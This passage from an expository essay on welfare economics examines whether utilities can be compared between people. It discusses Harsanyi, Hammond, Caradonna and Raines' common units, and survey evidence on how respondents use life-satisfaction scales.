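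Observers may disagree about how one person's welfare compares with another's. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough, because the same psychological laws govern everyone, and Ben's biology and upbringing would fully explain why he responds to life as he does. But two observers can agree on why Ben enjoys solitude, and on how much he would give up for it, and still disagree about whether a contented hermit has a better life than a contented host. If each observer answers according to their own preferences, the method produces a separate common scale for each observer. It is also unclear what remains of an observer who has taken on all of Ben's tastes.

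The economist Peter Hammond accepted that comparisons of welfare between people involve values, and he treated them as purely ethical judgments. On his proposal, saying that a pound is worth twice as much to Ann as to Ben means that we ought to be willing to take two pounds from Ben to give one to Ann. This answers Arrow's complaint, since the utilities come from our ethical choices. It also explains why people who agree on every fact about Ann and Ben can still compare them differently.

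On this proposal, the comparison can no longer justify the choice, because the scale already records it. Someone deciding whether to take two pounds from Ben learns nothing from a scale based on that decision. The proposal may also leave the two axioms without content. An observer who follows the product rule can redefine each person's utility as the logarithm of the old number. The rule then becomes a sum, which satisfies translation invariance, although no ranking has changed. The axiom therefore restricts our ethics only if something other than our ethics fixes the scale.

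### A unit that everyone shares

In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities would take an "outside thing" that both could measure. Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines build on this idea in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. Their common standard is a family of changes to outcomes, such as adding t litres to everyone's water ration. Adding nothing must leave the outcome unchanged, and adding 2 litres and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. The changes are defined without reference to anyone's preferences.

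A family of changes, one for each amount t, is a unit for a person's utility if making change t raises that utility by exactly t, wherever the person starts. A group's utilities are comparable if the same family is a unit for every member. For example, if each person's utility is their amount of one good plus some function of their amount of a second good, the first good provides a common unit, even if that function differs from person to person.

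Not every set of utilities passes this test. Suppose Ann and Ben rank all outcomes the same way, but Ben's utility is always the square of Ann's. A change that takes Ann from 0.2 to 0.3 takes Ben from 0.04 to 0.09, so she gains 0.1 and he gains 0.05. A change that takes her from 0.7 to 0.8 takes him from 0.49 to 0.64, so she gains 0.1 again but he gains 0.15. No family of changes can therefore raise both utilities by the same amount everywhere. Multiplying Ben's numbers by a constant would not help, because the ratio of his gain to hers varies.

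For most sets of utilities, a simple test is whether, at every outcome, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. The test fails if, at some outcome, we can find weights for the people, adding up to 1 and possibly negative, that make the effects of every small change cancel. When Ann's utility is 0.2, any small change moves Ben's utility 0.4 times as fast as hers, so the effects cancel with weights of −2/3 for Ann and 5/3 for Ben.

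The definition compares steps on people's utility scales but doesn't fix the ends of those scales. Comparable utilities remain comparable if we add a different constant to each person's utility or multiply everyone's by the same positive number. Because adding different constants can change who appears worse off, the minimum and the rank-weighted sum require more than a common unit.

The test also does not detect differences in how much people feel. Under the test, two people with the same preferences have utilities in a common unit only if those utilities differ by a constant. Suppose Ann and Ben rank outcomes identically, but everything matters half as much to Ben. The correct utilities, v for Ann and v/2 for Ben, fail the test, while the incorrect ones, v for both, pass. Caradonna and Raines disclaim any theory of what people actually experience. They offer a benchmark for when a planner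 may consistently treat utilities as measured in one unit, which is weaker than the interpersonal comparison Arrow rejected.

A group may also have several common units that lead to different rankings. For example, in lotteries over sums of money where everyone prefers more money to less, one common unit shifts probability from the smallest prize to the largest. The matching utilities all have ranges of the same length, and adding them gives relative utilitarianism. Another unit multiplies the probability of every prize except the smallest by the same factor. The matching utilities are logarithms of expected utility, and adding them gives the product rule. Suppose A = (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) list three people's expected utilities, with the smallest prize at 0 and the largest at 1. The first unit then favours A and the second favours B. Caradonna and Raines greatly narrow the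 choice of unit but don't settle it. They prove that, for groups whose preferences are diverse enough, every common unit is one of these two types or a mixture of them, though the first type can also shift probability in other directions.

Sometimes no common unit exists. A unit has to be something that everyone wants more of. If three selfish people must divide an entire cake among themselves, no change in the division benefits all three, so their utilities cannot be compared, even though this is a case where we would particularly like to compare them.

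Caradonna and Raines also apply the definition to taxes. A planner must raise a fixed amount from three households by taxing one of two goods. If the unit is a proportional increase in all of a household's consumption, taxing the first good does less harm, with a total loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the second. If the planner instead adds up losses in money at fixed reference prices, taxing the second good looks better, with a loss of 1.31 against 1.55 for the first. They call the money total incoherent because no common unit underlies it. The proportional unit is coherent, but it counts a pound lost by a household with an income of 2 half as much as a pound lost by one with an income of 1. An egalitarian may welcome this weighting, but it is a judgement about fairness as much as about measurement.

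### Whether one person's steps are equal

Most evidence on how people use bounded scales comes from surveys that ask how satisfied they are with their lives, often from 0 to 10. Comparing Ann's steps with Ben's requires first knowing whether each person's own steps are equal. If moving from 2 to 3 is a bigger improvement for Ben than moving from 8 to 9, his scale has no constant unit to compare with Ann's.

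The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that virtually any finding from graded happiness scales can be reversed by assigning different numbers to the grades. Suppose two groups answer on a three-grade scale. In the first group, 20 per cent choose the bottom grade, 30 per cent the middle and 50 per cent the top. In the second, the shares are 5, 55 and 40 per cent. If the grades count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the second group is happier on average, by 0.675 to 0.65. If the middle grade counts as 0.3, the first group is happier, by 0.59 to 0.565. The order switches when the middle grade is worth 0.4. Such a reversal is impossible only if one group has at least as large a share of people above every grade boundary as the other.

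Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied whether people use scales so unevenly by surveying 549 people in the United Kingdom and 578 in the United States in April 2026. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then dragged a slider for each number along a line so that the distances between numbers matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random places to avoid suggesting an answer.

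Kaiser and Lepinteur score how unevenly each person spaces the points on a scale, from 0 if all the gaps are equal to 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, after corrections for low effort. About 36 per cent said they meant the gaps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and few scored above 0.5. Three other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. One of them compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures.

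For comparison, the relabelling that makes the two groups in the Bond and Lang example tie scores 0.2, slightly more than the average respondent. The square-root curve that made the sum misrank X and Y scores about 0.25 on an 11-point scale, and a gentler curve of the same kind would make them tie at about 0.18. Ordinary unevenness can therefore overturn a close ranking if it bends the scale in the right direction. But Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the pattern of uneven gaps varies from person to person, with almost no connection to age, income or other traits. Much of the unevenness should therefore cancel in a sum over a large population, though not in a rule that depends on one person.

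They also recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of these estimates, but only 25 per cent if the relabelling was no more uneven than the average respondent's scale. The papers' main results almost never reversed under such mild relabelling if they were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The sizes of effects, which welfare totals depend on, were much less stable. In American survey data on 1.2 million people, if the steps on the scale are equal, making up for unemployment would take about $226,000 a year for someone with an income of $54,000. If the steps are mildly unequal, the figure could be anywhere between $186,000 and $312,000. Unemployment is bad for people across that whole range, but a planner who weighs one person's lost job against other people's higher incomes needs to know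 the size of the harm.

Some evidence from behaviour also suggests that steps are nearly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing or health predicted whether they later quit. The relationship was close to a straight line. This shows equal steps only if equal losses of satisfaction add equally to the chance of quitting, which nobody has checked independently.

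These results give no evidence about the origin, and they give evidence about the unit only within one person's life. Ann and Ben could both space their numbers evenly while Ben's whole scale covered half the range of welfare that Ann's did. Barrington Leigh (2024) finds that some people use only a few focal values on the scale, and that this is more common among people with less education and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes. This coarse rounding is a separate problem from differences in origin or unit, and it makes the benefits of education and income look smaller than they are.

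### Whether one person's 70 is another's 80

To compare scales between people, researchers need something that is the same for everyone. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) used calibration questions, which ought to have the same true answer for every respondent. Some asked how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region was on an invented map. Others described a situation, such as someone's memory problems, and asked for a rating. Respondents answered 18 of these questions, and 33 about their own well-being, on a slider from 0 to 100. The main sample was 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were younger and better educated than the general population.

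Different groups' answers to the calibration questions lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and so did individuals' answers in a longer follow-up survey. Two numbers therefore describe how a person uses the scale. If w is what the average respondent would report in the same situation, this person reports

60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60).

The shifter relates to the origin and the stretcher to the unit. On average, the shifter is 0 and the stretcher is 1. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the shifter has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and that 95 per cent of people have stretchers between 0.4 and 1.6. A person whose stretcher is one standard deviation above the average, at about 1.3, reports a difference of 40 points on the average scale as 52 points, while someone one standard deviation below the average reports it as 28. The ratio is almost two to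 one, so the mismatch between Ann and Ben in the third row of the table is quite ordinary.

Stretchers also move the ends of the scale. With no shift, a person with a stretcher of 1.3 would report 0 in a situation that the average respondent rates at 14, while someone with a stretcher of 0.7 would report 18 in a situation the average respondent rates at 0. These figures extend the straight line beyond the range of the questions, which avoided extremes. They suggest that even a shared label such as "lowest level possible" does not make 0 mean the same thing to everyone.

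These habits are hard to remove from the data. Economists who follow the same people over time often compare each person only with their own average, which corrects for a fixed shifter but not for the stretcher. Age, income, education and other measured traits accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent in stretchers, so correcting for group membership would miss most of it. In people who took a second survey, typically seven weeks later, about half the variation in shifters and nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretchers persisted. Differences in stretchers, which set the unit of each person's scale, are therefore more stable than differences in shifters, and they also distort a utilitarian sum more.

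Correcting for scale use had little effect on which groups reported more life satisfaction, but more on which reported less anxiety. Groups used the scale similarly near 70, the average for life satisfaction, but differently near 55, where the answers about anxiety lie. Inequality changed more, because correcting for scale use and removing random error in people's answers together cut the variance of well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing the error. A rule that subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean would therefore overstate the loss from inequality by more than 40 per cent if it used the raw reports.

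Benjamin and colleagues tested the method on height and weight, which can be measured independently. People rated their own height on the slider and also gave it in feet and inches. Before calibration, people whose actual height was one standard deviation greater rated themselves 0.49 standard deviations taller. After calibration, the figure was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. This is good evidence that calibration removes real differences in how people use numbers, but nobody can run the same check on life satisfaction because it has no independent measure.

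The method also depends on people using the scale for circles much as they use it for their lives. Questions about circles, lines and regions have the most certain answers but are the furthest from well-being, and respondents who gave high ratings on them rated their own well-being only slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. For the described situations the correlation was 0.39. That may be because these questions are closer to well-being, but respondents may also fill in missing details from their own lives, so that they are no longer all rating the same situation.

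The correction is too noisy to use for individuals, because it would require dividing by an estimate of each person's stretcher, and with 18 questions that estimate is rough and sometimes close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for whole groups. A planner who wants to maximise average welfare can use the corrected average, but a planner who follows the minimum or a rank-weighted sum has to know which people are worst off.

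Even a perfect correction would compare only people's reports. Suppose Ann and Ben give the same ratings to every circle and every described situation, and both rate their own lives at 70. The calibration puts them at the same level. But Ben could feel everything, including the described situations, half as strongly as Ann and still give the same answers. To count their lives as equally good, a planner has to assume that people who rate the same situations the same way are affected by them to the same degree.
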